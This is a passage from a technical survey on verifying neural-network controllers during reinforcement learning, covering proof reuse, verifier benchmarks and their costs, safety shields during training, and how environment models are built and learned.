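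Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property in the comparison, and Verisig 2.0 verified eight. Six of the other eight involved properties that Verisig 2.0 does not support, which explains part of the difference. The Trainify controllers earned about the same reward as controllers trained in the ordinary way. They lost less reward when small amounts of noise disturbed the measured state, because a slightly wrong measurement often falls in the same box as the true state and leads to the same action.

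### Estimating gradients from repeated verification

*Design-while-Verify* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the exact state as input and uses an existing tool to compute the closed loop's reachable set. The controller must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. If the computed set overlaps the unsafe region, the safety score is minus the size of the overlap. Otherwise, it is the distance between the two. A second score does the same for the goal, with the signs reversed. An alternative score treats the last computed set as a uniform distribution and measures how far one would have to move it to match the goal or the unsafe region.

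The tools do not provide gradients, so the program estimates them much as VEL does, by verifying two slightly different versions of the weights and comparing their scores.

Training a controller for the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, took 9 to 12 rounds on average. Each round took 72 seconds with the verifier POLAR and 516 seconds with ReachNN. For a system with three state variables, each round took 23 seconds with POLAR and 195 seconds with ReachNN. For a linear cruise control with a linear controller, each round took only 6 seconds, but training took more than 60 rounds. Wang and colleagues do not give the size of their neural networks.

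They also measured whether tighter bounds are worth the extra time. On the oscillator, the tighter setting of ReachNN reduced the number of rounds from about nine to seven, but each round took 780 seconds instead of 516, so the total time rose from 77 minutes to 91. A looser check can therefore be the better choice during training, provided its bounds still show which way to move the weights.

Any overlap between the computed set and the goal improves the scores, so a good score does not mean that every trajectory reaches the goal. After training, Wang and colleagues therefore divide the starting set into pieces and keep those from which the whole computed set enters the goal. For one oscillator controller, they proved arrival from 60 percent of the starting set, a square with sides of only 0.02.

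Estimating gradients this way becomes inefficient for larger networks. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has about 4,400 weights and biases. Each pair of verifier runs measures how the score changes along one direction, so measuring the effect of each weight and bias separately would take about 8,800 runs. Certified training gets all these effects from one calculation, but it needs a verifier whose bounds are differentiable.

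### Lengthening the proof as the controller improves

Bounds over many time steps are least useful at the start of training. An untrained controller may drive nearby states apart, and approximation errors then grow so quickly that the bounds for step 50 are almost useless for improving the controller. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) start with a short horizon and lengthen it as training succeeds. One of their examples is a drone that needs 50 steps to pass a series of obstacles.

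The drone must still be safe at steps 1 to 49 when the horizon is extended, so the program stores states that violated the safety limits, or nearly did, at any stage. Its loss combines the ordinary reward, the violations in simulated runs and a differentiable bound on the states reachable within the current horizon.

Wu and colleagues also train several controllers instead of one. When a controller is provably safe from some starting states, the program saves it for those states and trains another for the rest. Later training cannot undo the saved proof, and each new controller has an easier task. However, the system needs a table that assigns a controller to each starting state.

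The tests of the method covered lane following, driving around obstacles and three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. Some of the proofs cover ten times as many steps as those for the best competing methods, without a large loss of reward. In simulation, the controllers also stayed safe well beyond the steps the proofs cover. The plant in these proofs is a ReLU network, so the guarantee depends on how well that network describes the real system.

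To save time, the program also reuses information from earlier verification runs, since consecutive controllers differ only slightly.

### Reusing the branch-and-bound tree

A branch-and-bound verifier finishes with a tree of boxes, with the original box at the root and the boxes that passed at the leaves. Incremental verification can reuse this tree after an update by starting from the leaves. Ugare and colleagues proposed this kind of reuse for modified networks in 2023.

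For example, proving with crude bounds that the controller a = −0.5x stays in [−0.8, 0.8] required splitting the range of x into quarters. A verifier that starts from scratch checks the whole range, then two halves, then four quarters, for seven calculations in all. If training changes the controller to a = −0.6x, the verifier can go straight to the four quarters, and all of them pass.

If k drops to 0.2 instead, the two outer quarters fail because their limit is now 0.82. The verifier cuts each of them once more, and all the new boxes pass. This takes eight calculations, compared with 11 when starting from scratch. At k = 0.05, the verifier finds a real counterexample after further cuts.

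This kind of reuse stays sound after a weight update of any size, because the verifier recomputes every bound with the new weights and reuses only the places to cut. A large update can make the old cuts useless, which slows verification but cannot lead to a false proof.

Skipping failed boxes by starting from the leaves saves only about half of the bound calculations, because a binary tree with a million leaves has 999,999 boxes above them. Shi and colleagues gained more by loading their training boxes, a factor of three for the six-variable quadrotor and seven for a pendulum. This is probably because training had already chosen good cuts and adjusted the weights to those boxes.

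### Reusing learned conflicts

Verifiers that search through activation patterns can save a different kind of result, which is a combination of unit states that cannot occur. In the network g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − ½), the second unit can be active only if x is at least ½, and the first unit must then be active too. The second unit therefore cannot be active while the first is inactive. Once a solver has recorded this conflict, it can skip every pattern that contains it. In a larger network with many undetermined units, this one conflict would remove a quarter of the candidate patterns.

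The conflict applies to one set of weights. It remains valid for other questions about the same network, as long as the new input region lies inside the one for which the solver derived it. This helps when a program tests regions of different sizes to find the largest safe one, or checks several safety properties of the same controller.

After a weight update, the old conflict may no longer hold. If training changes the second unit to ReLU(x + 0.1), the two units take the combination of states that the conflict rules out at x = −0.05. A verifier that still skipped this combination could miss a counterexample. A learned conflict is therefore safe to reuse only if the weights it depends on have not changed or the solver checks it again. With thousands of conflicts, checking each one after an update takes much of the time that reuse was meant to save.

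### Networks with interval weights

An update needs no new verification if the earlier proof covered a range of weights that includes the new ones. An interval-weight network has a lower and an upper limit for each weight instead of a single value. A verifier computes one reachable set that contains every state the closed loop can reach with any controller within these limits. The set remains valid as long as training keeps the weights within the limits. REVEL's boxes of safe shield parameters work in the same way, but a shield has far fewer parameters than a network.

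We can write our one-dimensional controller as a = −p ReLU(ux) + q ReLU(−vx), with p = q = 0.5 and u = v = 1. Suppose each of the four weights may change by up to r. For positive x, the product pu replaces k, and its smallest value is (0.5 − r)(1 − r). The proof requires this product to be at least 0.125, which holds for r up to about 0.317. By symmetry, the same limit applies to q and v. If no update changes a weight by more than 0.001, one proof covers at least 316 updates.

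For larger networks, the permitted range can be much smaller. By the earlier worst-case calculation for a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, a proof that still holds when the action changes by up to 0.2 allows each weight to change by only about 0.00005. Adam, a popular training algorithm, often changes weights by about 0.001 in a single step at its usual learning rate, which is 20 times as much.

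A tighter analysis would permit wider weight intervals, but wide intervals loosen the verifier's bounds, because multiplying two intervals gives a wider result than multiplying an interval by a number. The verifier then needs more cuts, or fails to prove the safety of a controller that it could have verified with fixed weights.

One remedy is to update only the last layer. The hidden layers then compute the same values as before, so the verifier can keep all its bounds on them as long as the set of states doesn't change. In the network with 64 units in its last hidden layer, a weight change of 0.003 moves the output by at most 0.192, so the tolerance is about 60 times as large. But the controller can then only recombine what its hidden layers already compute.

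### Contraction and small changes in the action

A loop that brings nearby states together is also less sensitive to updates. Li and colleagues describe how to verify this property, called contraction, with alpha-beta-CROWN. In its simplest form, contraction requires the distance between any two states to shrink by at least a fixed factor ρ < 1 at every step. Their version lets the distance measure vary across the state space and compares only nearby states.

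Suppose the old loop contracts by the factor ρ, and an update changes the next state by at most δ from any current state. After one step from the same starting state, the old and new trajectories are at most δ apart. In the next step, this gap shrinks to at most ρδ, and the update again adds at most δ. The gap therefore never exceeds δ/(1 − ρ).

For the controller a = −0.5x, ρ is 0.5. Its trajectories stay in [−0.8, 0.8], which leaves a distance of 0.2 to the unsafe states. The controller therefore remains safe if its action changes by at most 0.1, since 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. This limit applies to the total change since the last proof, so if each update changes the action by at most 0.002, the proof covers 50 updates.

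The verifier still has to bound δ by comparing the old and new networks over all relevant states. This comparison involves only a single pass through each network, even when the safety property covers thousands of steps. But the contraction proof involves pairs of states, so it has twice as many variables as an ordinary one-step check. For a quadrotor with six state variables, the verifier has to search a twelve-dimensional space.

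### Whether loose bounds hold back the controller

Training on loose bounds can rule out good controllers. In the one-dimensional example, the crude bound on [0.4, 0.8] forced k up to 0.25, although k = 0.125 is safe. If small actions save fuel, the controller uses more fuel than necessary. The network may also learn to be smooth merely because smooth functions have tighter bounds.

The published results show little sign of such a loss. Trainify's rewards matched those of ordinary training, and Shi and colleagues proved larger regions of attraction than CEGIS did. But a large region doesn't show that a controller is fast or efficient, and their comparison covers neither. Their loss function also explicitly rewards larger regions, which may explain part of the gain. Using smaller boxes reduces the problem, as it does for k, until there are too many to process.

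### Whether training can take full-sized steps

The second difficulty arises when every controller must be proved safe before it runs. None of the training loops above requires this. They start with unverified weights and use the checks to reach a controller that passes, so their intermediate controllers can be unsafe. To guarantee that every controller it runs is safe, the program would have to keep the old controller running until the new one passes.

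With interval weights, the program can move any weight that leaves its proved interval back into it after each step and then prove new intervals, as REVEL does for its shields. If the intervals extend only 0.00005 in each direction and some weight has to move by 0.5 during training, this takes at least 10,000 proofs. At 49 seconds each, which is how long the quadrotor proof took after certified training, the proofs would take more than five days.

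Reusing the branch-and-bound tree doesn't limit the size of a training step, but each update needs a new check, which can be slow after a large step. A program can try the full step first and halve it whenever the verifier fails to prove the new controller safe. If the old proof held with some margin, a small enough step will usually pass, but training may then progress so slowly that verifying a few large steps from scratch takes less time.

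## Can current verifiers keep pace with training?

When Anderson and colleagues called verification inside a learning loop "computationally infeasible" in 2020, they were judging the verifiers of that time. A cruise-control benchmark gives an idea of how much faster verifiers have become. The lead car brakes suddenly, and the verifier must prove that the car behind keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 units. In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019), the tool NNV took 305 seconds to prove this. In 2025, NNV took 27 seconds and another tool, JuliaReach, took 0.6. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because the 2019 proof ran on a desktop computer and the 2025 proofs on a 64-core server.

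Two annual competitions test verifiers more broadly. VNN-COMP covers networks alone, and a category of ARCH-COMP covers closed loops with neural controllers.

### How the competitions score verifiers

Each problem in VNN-COMP consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it reaches no verdict, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. On each benchmark, a set of related problems, the best tool scores 100 and the others receive a proportional score.

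The time limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 problems with a limit of 3.6 minutes each. A tool that solves a problem in one second earns no more than one that solves it just before the limit. A high rank therefore means that a tool can solve many problems within minutes, not that it is fast enough to run thousands of times during training.

Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Alpha-beta-CROWN came first among the 13 tools, followed by Vibecheck and PyRAT. Teams could choose between computers of equal cost, with or without a GPU. The eight best tools all used a GPU, while the three that ran on ordinary processors came ninth, eleventh and twelfth. This fits Li and colleagues' argument that verifiers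 scale better on GPUs, although the tools also differ in other ways.

The organizers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample disproves a property only if it meets the original conditions exactly on a reference computer. Many verifiers' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but a controller's chip rounds numbers, so a proof with almost no margin may still not hold on the chip.

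A new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, could also help with repeated verification because it allows a property to involve several networks, or the same network several times. Users can now state, for example, that a new controller's action never differs from the old one's by more than 0.1.

Each tool in ARCH-COMP runs on the same server, and the organizers publish its verdict and running time for each problem without ranking the tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of five tools on 12 benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools on the same benchmarks and mentions notable speedups for JuliaReach on some of them after its developers reworked its libraries.

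### Which closed loops the tools can verify

The next table shows results from 2025 for CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV. The last column gives the fastest and slowest successful proofs.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Control steps | Tools with a proof | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora, tanh controller | 4 | 3 layers of 20 units | 10 | 4 of 4 | 0.4 to 64 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 50 | 4 of 4 | 0.6 to 27 |
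| Attitude control | 6 | 3 layers of 64 units | 30 | 3 of 4 | 3.4 to 5.7 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 layer of 500 units | 50 | 3 of 4 | 8 to 16 |
| Navigation, trained on sets | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | 30 | 4 of 4 | 2 to 405 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 units | 30 | 2 of 4 | 129 to 423 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 layers of 64 units | 50 | 2 of 4 | 30 to 3,485 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 layers of 256 units | 40 | none | – |
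| Cart-pole | 4 | not stated | 500 | none | – |

The fifth tool, immrax, verified the cruise control in 0.07 seconds, but it solved a different problem. It models the network as adjusting its action continuously, while the other four tools hold the action constant between control steps. This difference can change the result. The other four all proved that a single pendulum reaches its safe range in time, but with continuous control, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum does not.

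No tool was best on every benchmark. CORA verified the quadrotor in 30 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. On a double pendulum, CROWN-Reach found a proof in 67 seconds, JuliaReach needed 40 minutes, and CORA reached no verdict. CROWN-Reach builds on alpha-beta-CROWN and can analyze the network on a GPU, but it analyzes the plant on CPUs. The published server specification lists no GPU, so it is hard to tell from these times how fast CROWN-Reach would be with one.

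Violations were usually quick to find. On the airplane benchmark, which has twelve state variables and an unsafe controller, all four tools in the table found a violation in 3 to 36 seconds. During training, a verifier could therefore reject many bad controllers quickly and spend most of its time on the good ones.

The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so approximation errors can accumulate over 500 steps. CORA found a proof in about four minutes after its developers cut the range of each starting variable to 40 percent of its original width, which left 2.6 percent of the original volume of starting states.

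In the docking benchmark, the spacecraft's starting coordinates are between 70 and 106 meters, and its speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear speed limit, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's computed set of states grew out of control even though the simulated trajectories looked stable. JuliaReach found a proof for half the range of starting velocities. Mandal and colleagues verified a docking controller, but they trained it together with a certificate, used only 20 units per layer and started the spacecraft much closer to the target.

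Progress has been uneven from year to year. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* describes speedups of up to tenfold for returning tools. A year later, CORA and NNV were somewhat faster on selected benchmarks, but the returning tools had verified only one additional problem.

### How certificates scale with the number of state variables

The ARCH-COMP proofs cover at most 40 seconds of operation. A verifier can give a guarantee without a time limit by checking a certificate, such as a Lyapunov function, over a region of states. It then analyzes only one step, but the region may have many dimensions.

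In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the final proof took 49 seconds for a quadrotor with six state variables and 0.8 hours, or 59 times as long, for one with eight. If every two additional variables multiplied the time by 59, ten variables would take about two days and twelve almost four months. This is a rough extrapolation from two different systems, one of which uses LiDAR, but it shows how quickly proof time can rise even for networks with eight units per hidden layer.

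CORA's proof for a quadrotor with twelve variables is less general because six of the variables start at exactly zero and the proof covers only five seconds. Certificates aren't limited to a fixed number of variables either. Korda's examples with polynomial Lyapunov functions had up to 50 state variables.

Researchers often check certificates with SMT solvers such as dReal, which handles nonlinear functions and accepts a small numerical tolerance. Li and colleagues argue that alpha-beta-CROWN can solve many of the same problems and scales much better. They also built an interface that accepts existing dReal scripts after a one-line change. But they develop alpha-beta-CROWN themselves, and their tutorial gives no running times for this comparison.

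Alpha-beta-CROWN also requires more preparation for some problems. Its input region has to be a box, but a Lyapunov function usually proves stability on a region with a curved boundary. The user therefore has to rewrite the condition to exempt states in the box but outside that region, as Shi and colleagues' measure of violation does.

Newer methods try to reduce the number of boxes. Clip-and-Verify, an extension of alpha-beta-CROWN, uses linear bounds to clip away parts of a box that don't need further analysis. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a page that collects published results, lists figures for a benchmark of Lyapunov-stable controllers. Alpha-beta-CROWN verified 40 properties both with and without clipping. Clipping reduced the number of boxes from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. It is unclear whether these times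 are averages or totals, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that each box takes longer to process with clipping, which offsets most of the savings.

### How many checks fit into a training run

The figures calculated in this part were not measured in experiments. Anderson and colleagues' training runs lasted 100,000 to 400,000 simulated steps. If an algorithm updates the network after every step, a run of 200,000 steps produces 200,000 controllers.

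Many algorithms instead run one controller for a while and then make a series of updates from the collected data. With 1,000 steps per batch, only 200 controllers act on the plant. If the aim is to keep the plant safe during training, the verifier only has to check those 200, because the intermediate versions never control the plant.

The next table shows some of the 2025 running times multiplied by three different numbers of checks. The middle column is for checking every 100th update in a run of 200,000.

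| Proof | Time per check | 200 checks | 2,000 checks | 200,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tora, JuliaReach | 0.36 s | 1.2 min | 12 min | 20 hours |
| Cruise control, CORA | 3.1 s | 10 min | 1.7 hours | 7 days |
| Quadrotor, CORA | 30 s | 1.7 hours | 17 hours | 70 days |
| Navigation with ordinary training, CORA | 423 s | 24 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| Quadrotor, CROWN-Reach | 3,485 s | 8 days | 81 days | 22 years |

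If verification can take one day in total, each check can take up to 0.43 seconds when we check every update, 43 seconds when we check every hundredth, and 7.2 minutes when we check once per batch.

- **Every update:** this is affordable only for the easiest problems, such as Tora with four state variables, three layers of 20 units and ten control steps.
- **Every hundredth update:** this is affordable for the quadrotor with twelve state variables and three layers of 64 units, if the verifier is as fast as CORA and the starting set is equally limited. Shi and colleagues' proof for six state variables would slightly exceed the budget, at 27 hours.
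- **Once per batch:** this adds the ordinary navigation controller, which has four state variables and two layers of 64 units. Shi and colleagues' six-variable proof would take less than three hours in total.
- **Only at the end:** this remains the realistic choice for Shi and colleagues' quadrotor with eight state variables, for which 200 proofs would take almost a week. It also applies to the racing car with 41 LiDAR rays, unless verifiers have become far faster on that problem since 2020.

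The 2020 judgment is therefore out of date for small controllers with few measurements, if the program doesn't need a proof after every update. It still holds for larger problems. More computers would help with some of these, but several tools already analyze pieces of the starting set in parallel, so the times in the table include part of that gain.

A partial check is fast enough to run after every update. Shi and colleagues' training steps for the six-variable quadrotor took about 0.36 seconds each. But by the end of training, one step covered only about 0.1 percent of the boxes, far too few to prove the current controller correct.

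### Why benchmark times may be too optimistic

The networks in the 2025 benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the benchmarks' starting sets are often narrow. The unicycle's starting position, for example, varies by only 0.05 along each axis, while the vehicle has to travel about 10 units to its goal. A proof for such a small set can't guarantee safety during training if the controller has to start from many different places.

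Some benchmarks have also been simplified. In VerticalCAS, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may respond with several different accelerations. The full problem requires safety for every choice, but the tools analyzed only pilots who always pick the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Fixing the choice this way leaves far fewer trajectories to analyze.

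The training method greatly affected how hard the two navigation controllers were to verify, though they have the same size and task. One was trained on whole sets of states and the other on individual states. CORA verified the controller trained on sets in 2 seconds and the ordinary one in 423. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 25 pieces for the first and 640 for the second. JuliaReach and NNV verified only the first. Running times measured on controllers designed to be easy to verify can therefore greatly underestimate those for ordinary controllers.

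Competitions also test only controllers that have finished training. Early controllers may drive nearby states apart and make the verifier's bounds useless. CORA's developers tuned its settings for every benchmark, and other teams chose how to divide the starting sets. An engineer can't repeat this work for each of thousands of updates, so a training program would need settings that work for all of its controllers, or a reliable way to choose them automatically.

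To verify a closed loop that includes a camera, we have to specify every image the camera could produce in each state of the plant, and faster computers alone cannot solve this problem. A common test for image networks avoids it by checking whether the output stays the same when each pixel of a given image changes by at most a small amount. The permitted images then form a box, which a verifier can handle.

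A moving camera produces a different kind of change. Suppose a robot follows a black line on a white floor. If the camera moves slightly to the side, some pixels at the edge of the line change from black to white. A box that contains both images must allow every shade for these pixels. If the line can appear anywhere, the box contains every possible image, including random noise. Even a controller that steers correctly for all real images would almost certainly fail a check over this box.

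We could instead model how the scene produces the image. Ivanov and colleagues did this for LiDAR by calculating each distance from the hallway's geometry, but their model left out reflective surfaces. A camera model would also have to include lighting, weather and the appearance of every object. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) lists unpredictable environments and components whose inner workings are unknown among the main difficulties in verifying autonomous systems.

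One of their case studies is an underwater vehicle that follows pipes or cables using sonar. Its developers verified the networks that label the sonar images and some aspects of the closed loop. They also tested their models in simulation and computed reachable sets during operation to account for uncertainty about the environment, such as ocean currents.

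## Must safety hold during training, and can the environment model be trusted?

If engineers train a controller in a simulator and then freeze it, they only need to prove that the final version is safe. Violations during training can even help, because the learner learns from them how the plant behaves in unsafe states.

This changes when the learner controls a physical machine, either from the start or because it continues learning after deployment to adapt to worn tires or a heavier load. The four responses offer different guarantees in these cases:

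| Response | Trained in a simulator, then frozen | Learning on a real machine |
|---|---|---|
| Safety monitor with a verified fallback | yes, while the monitor stays in place | yes, from the first step |
| Controller from an easily verified class | yes, after a successful proof | only if each version passes a proof before it runs |
| Proof of the finished controller only | yes, after a successful proof | no |
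| Checks inside the training loop | yes, after a full final proof | only if each version passes a full proof before it runs |

When learning continues after deployment, a proved controller already exists and can keep running while a verifier checks its successor. When learning starts from scratch on the machine, someone has to write such a controller. For a large network that changes often, the monitor is the only practical choice of the four, since it needs no new proof after an update.

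### What safeguards cost in reward and learning speed

Krasowski and colleagues screened 620 papers and found 47 with hard guarantees in both training and operation. They sorted the methods by how they deal with unsafe actions:

- **Replacement** substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute can come from a fallback policy or be a random choice among the safe actions.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the one the network proposed.
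- **Masking** lets the network choose only among safe actions in the first place.

Suppose the actuator of our one-dimensional plant can produce actions between −0.5 and 0.5. At x = 0.6, the safe actions range from −0.5 to 0.1, because x + a must not exceed 0.7. If the network outputs 0.3, the fallback a = −0.5x gives −0.3, random replacement gives any value from −0.5 to 0.1, and projection gives 0.1.

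Masking is easy when there are only a few actions, because a program can check each one and remove the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole action range, keeping its center fixed, until every action in it is safe. At x = 0.6, this leaves the range from −0.1 to 0.1, and the proposal of 0.3 becomes 0.06. The network can no longer choose −0.3, although it is safe. At x = 0.75, every safe action is negative, so no safe range centered on zero exists and the method fails.

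They tested the three methods on a pendulum that has to balance upright and on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover. The quadrotor has six state variables, two action variables and random disturbances. They combined the methods with five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. All three methods used the same invariant, and none of the safeguarded learners violated the safety requirement.

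The next table gives average rewards from 30 test runs on the quadrotor after training with two of the learning algorithms, PPO and TD3. Values closer to zero are better. The percentages show how often the safeguard changed an action. "Penalty" means that the learner lost some reward for each change.

| Safeguard | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
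| Random replacement | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Random replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Fallback replacement, penalty | −0.31 (8%) | −0.19 (1%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

For TD3 and for PPO with continuous actions, every safeguard raised the reward. Without one, both learners failed at the task and had violation rates of about 95 percent. PPO with discrete actions learned to hover safely without a safeguard, so its results show how much adding one can reduce the reward. Only random replacement with a penalty matched the reward of −0.11 achieved without a safeguard, while projection without a penalty reduced it to −0.34. Many of the PPO results have standard deviations of around 0.1 or more, so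 differences of a few hundredths mean little.

The result for TD3 without a safeguard is puzzling, because Krasowski and colleagues also say it converged fastest among the algorithms trained without one. Either it quickly settled on a bad policy or the tests differed from training, so it is unclear how much the safeguards helped.

Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement led to higher rewards during training than projection or masking. With a penalty, both replacement and projection led to higher rewards than training without safeguards. The safeguarded learners also started with higher rewards and converged about as fast or faster, probably in part because they had fewer actions to explore.

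Projection intervened more often because it leaves the plant at the edge of the safe set. In the example, the projected action of 0.1 can move the state to 0.8, where only actions from −0.5 to −0.1 are safe. A safe action chosen at random instead averages −0.2, which moves the state back towards the middle, where every action is safe. Projection also has to solve an optimization problem at each step, and small numerical errors sometimes left that problem without a solution. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable formulation of the problem.

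The choice of training data mattered as much as the choice of safeguard. When random replacement changed an action, the program could record either the proposed action or the executed one for training. PPO with discrete actions scored −0.13 when it learned from its own proposals and −0.42 when it learned from the executed actions, with interventions in 82 percent of steps. PPO is designed to learn from actions chosen by its current policy, which the replacement actions are not.

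These results suggest that a safeguard doesn't have to make learning slower or worse, but they come from two small stabilization tasks. Hovering well mostly means staying far from the safety limits. A racing car has to drive close to them, so a cautious safeguard could reduce its performance more. REVEL's tests, for example, included tasks on which a fixed shield did much worse than an updated one.

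### How engineers build a worst-case model

A guarantee on a real machine also depends on the worst-case model. Engineers can build one by bounding nonlinear functions with straight lines, as Anderson and colleagues did for REVEL. For an angle θ between 0 and 0.5 radians, for example, sin θ lies between 0.958θ and θ, and the model treats every value between them as possible. At θ = 0.5, the two lines are only 0.021 apart. A single pair of lines covering all angles up to a right angle would be 0.57 apart at the far end, so it is better to divide the range of angles into pieces, each with its own pair of lines.

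The model represents wind, friction and other influences that its equations leave out as a disturbance with a fixed limit. Engineers can compare this limit with recorded data. In the one-dimensional example, the disturbance at each step is w = next state − x − a. If the largest recorded value is 0.08, a limit of 0.1 covers the data, but it may not cover a storm if none occurred during the recordings.

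The assumed limit W on the size of w determines which controllers pass. Suppose the controller is a = −kx, with k between 0 and 1. From any state in [−1, 1], the next state is at most 1 − k + W away from zero, so the interval is an invariant if W is at most k. If W is larger than k, a steady gust can push the state past 1.

Suppose real gusts reach 0.15. If the engineer assumes a limit of 0.3, the model is too wide, and the verifier cannot prove a = −0.2x safe even though it is safe in the real wind. A limit of 0.1 makes the model too narrow. The verifier then proves a = −0.12x safe, but five real gusts of 0.15 in a row carry the state from 0.8 to 1.01. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes weaker gusts than the machine faces.

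Engineers can tell when an environment model is too wide, because the proof fails or the monitor intervenes constantly, but they get no sign that it is too narrow until the plant does something unexpected. They therefore have good reason to prefer wide limits, though these can leave the learner with only trivial safe behavior, such as keeping a car permanently parked at the roadside.

Good results in a simulator do not prove that the model is right. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for removing space debris, for which engineers had written 20 requirements. The requirements had appeared satisfactory in simulation, but tests on physical equipment exposed hardware limitations.

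### Acting safely under several possible models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, relaxed the assumption that one model is correct. Their learner starts with a list of possible models and takes only actions that are safe under all of them. After each step, it compares the observed state with each model's prediction and removes the models that do not fit.

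Suppose the actuator in the one-dimensional example may be twice as strong as expected, so the next state is either x + a + w or x + 2a + w. At x = 0.6, the first model permits actions from −1.3 to 0.1, and the second permits actions from −0.65 to 0.05. The learner must stay within the narrower range. If it chooses a = −0.3, the first model predicts a next state between 0.2 and 0.4, and the second predicts one between −0.1 and 0.1. If the observed state is 0.28, the learner can discard the second model and use the first model's wider range from then on.

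Some actions distinguish models better than others. With a = −0.05, the two predictions overlap, and the observation might not rule out either model. Fulton and Platzer therefore also propose a version that prefers actions likely to eliminate models.

Engineers create the list of models by editing an initial model. Each edit changes the plant's equations, the control program and the script that generates the safety proof, so every model on the list has its own proof. This takes too much computation to do while the machine is running, so they do most of it in advance.

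The result is still a worst-case guarantee, but it requires that at least one model on the list is correct at all times. If the actuator is 1.5 times as strong as expected, neither model in the example is correct. The learner also needs at least one action that is safe under every remaining model. If the list is long and the models are very different, there may be no such action.

The comparison between predicted and observed states does not depend on how the controller works, so engineers could add it to any of the four responses, including a frozen network verified years ago. The comparison can reveal that the environment model is wrong, but possibly only after the plant has left the safe set.

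### Learning the model from data

When nobody can write down a list of environment models, the program can learn a model from measurements. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents an algorithm called SPICE that does this. SPICE learns to predict the next state from the current state and the action, approximates the prediction with a linear formula near the current state, and allows for a limited error.

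SPICE then calculates which actions are safe by working backwards from the safety requirement to its weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition on the input that guarantees the requirement. For example, if the requirement is that x + 1 is positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1.

One of their examples is a car with a speed limit of 1. At each step, its speed changes by 0.1a plus an error of at most 0.01, and the current speed is 0.9. Looking two steps ahead in the worst case gives two conditions:

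- 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1
- 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1

The first requires a₀ to be at most 0.9, and the second requires a₀ + a₁ to be at most 0.8. If the car can accelerate or coast but not brake, a₀ can be at most 0.8. When the network proposes an acceleration of 1, SPICE therefore reduces it to 0.8. With an error limit of 0.04 instead of 0.01, the highest safe acceleration would be 0.2.

The remaining guarantee is probabilistic. If the model's error exceeds its limit with probability at most δ at each step, the state after i steps is safe with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.001, this is 99 percent after ten steps. The theorem covers only the few steps that SPICE looks ahead. Even if it covered 1,000 steps, the bound would fall to 37 percent. The theorem also assumes that the linear formula is accurate for every state within reach. The first controller has no guarantee, because SPICE has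 to run it to collect the data for its first model.

Anderson and colleagues tested SPICE on REVEL's ten control problems. They compared it with CPO and with CSC-MBPO, which trains a neural network to estimate how dangerous each action is in the long run. The table shows violations during training on five of the problems and the totals for all ten.

| Problem | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
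| Mountain Car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle to the side | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle in the way | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| All ten problems | 13,727 | 8,181 | 4,607 |

The SPICE paper reports 89 percent fewer violations than CPO and 73 percent fewer than CSC-MBPO. These figures average the reductions on each problem, so the large improvements on Mountain Car and one obstacle task strongly affect them. When violations are added up across all problems, SPICE had 66 percent fewer than CPO and 44 percent fewer than CSC-MBPO. Its rewards were close to CPO's in most cases.

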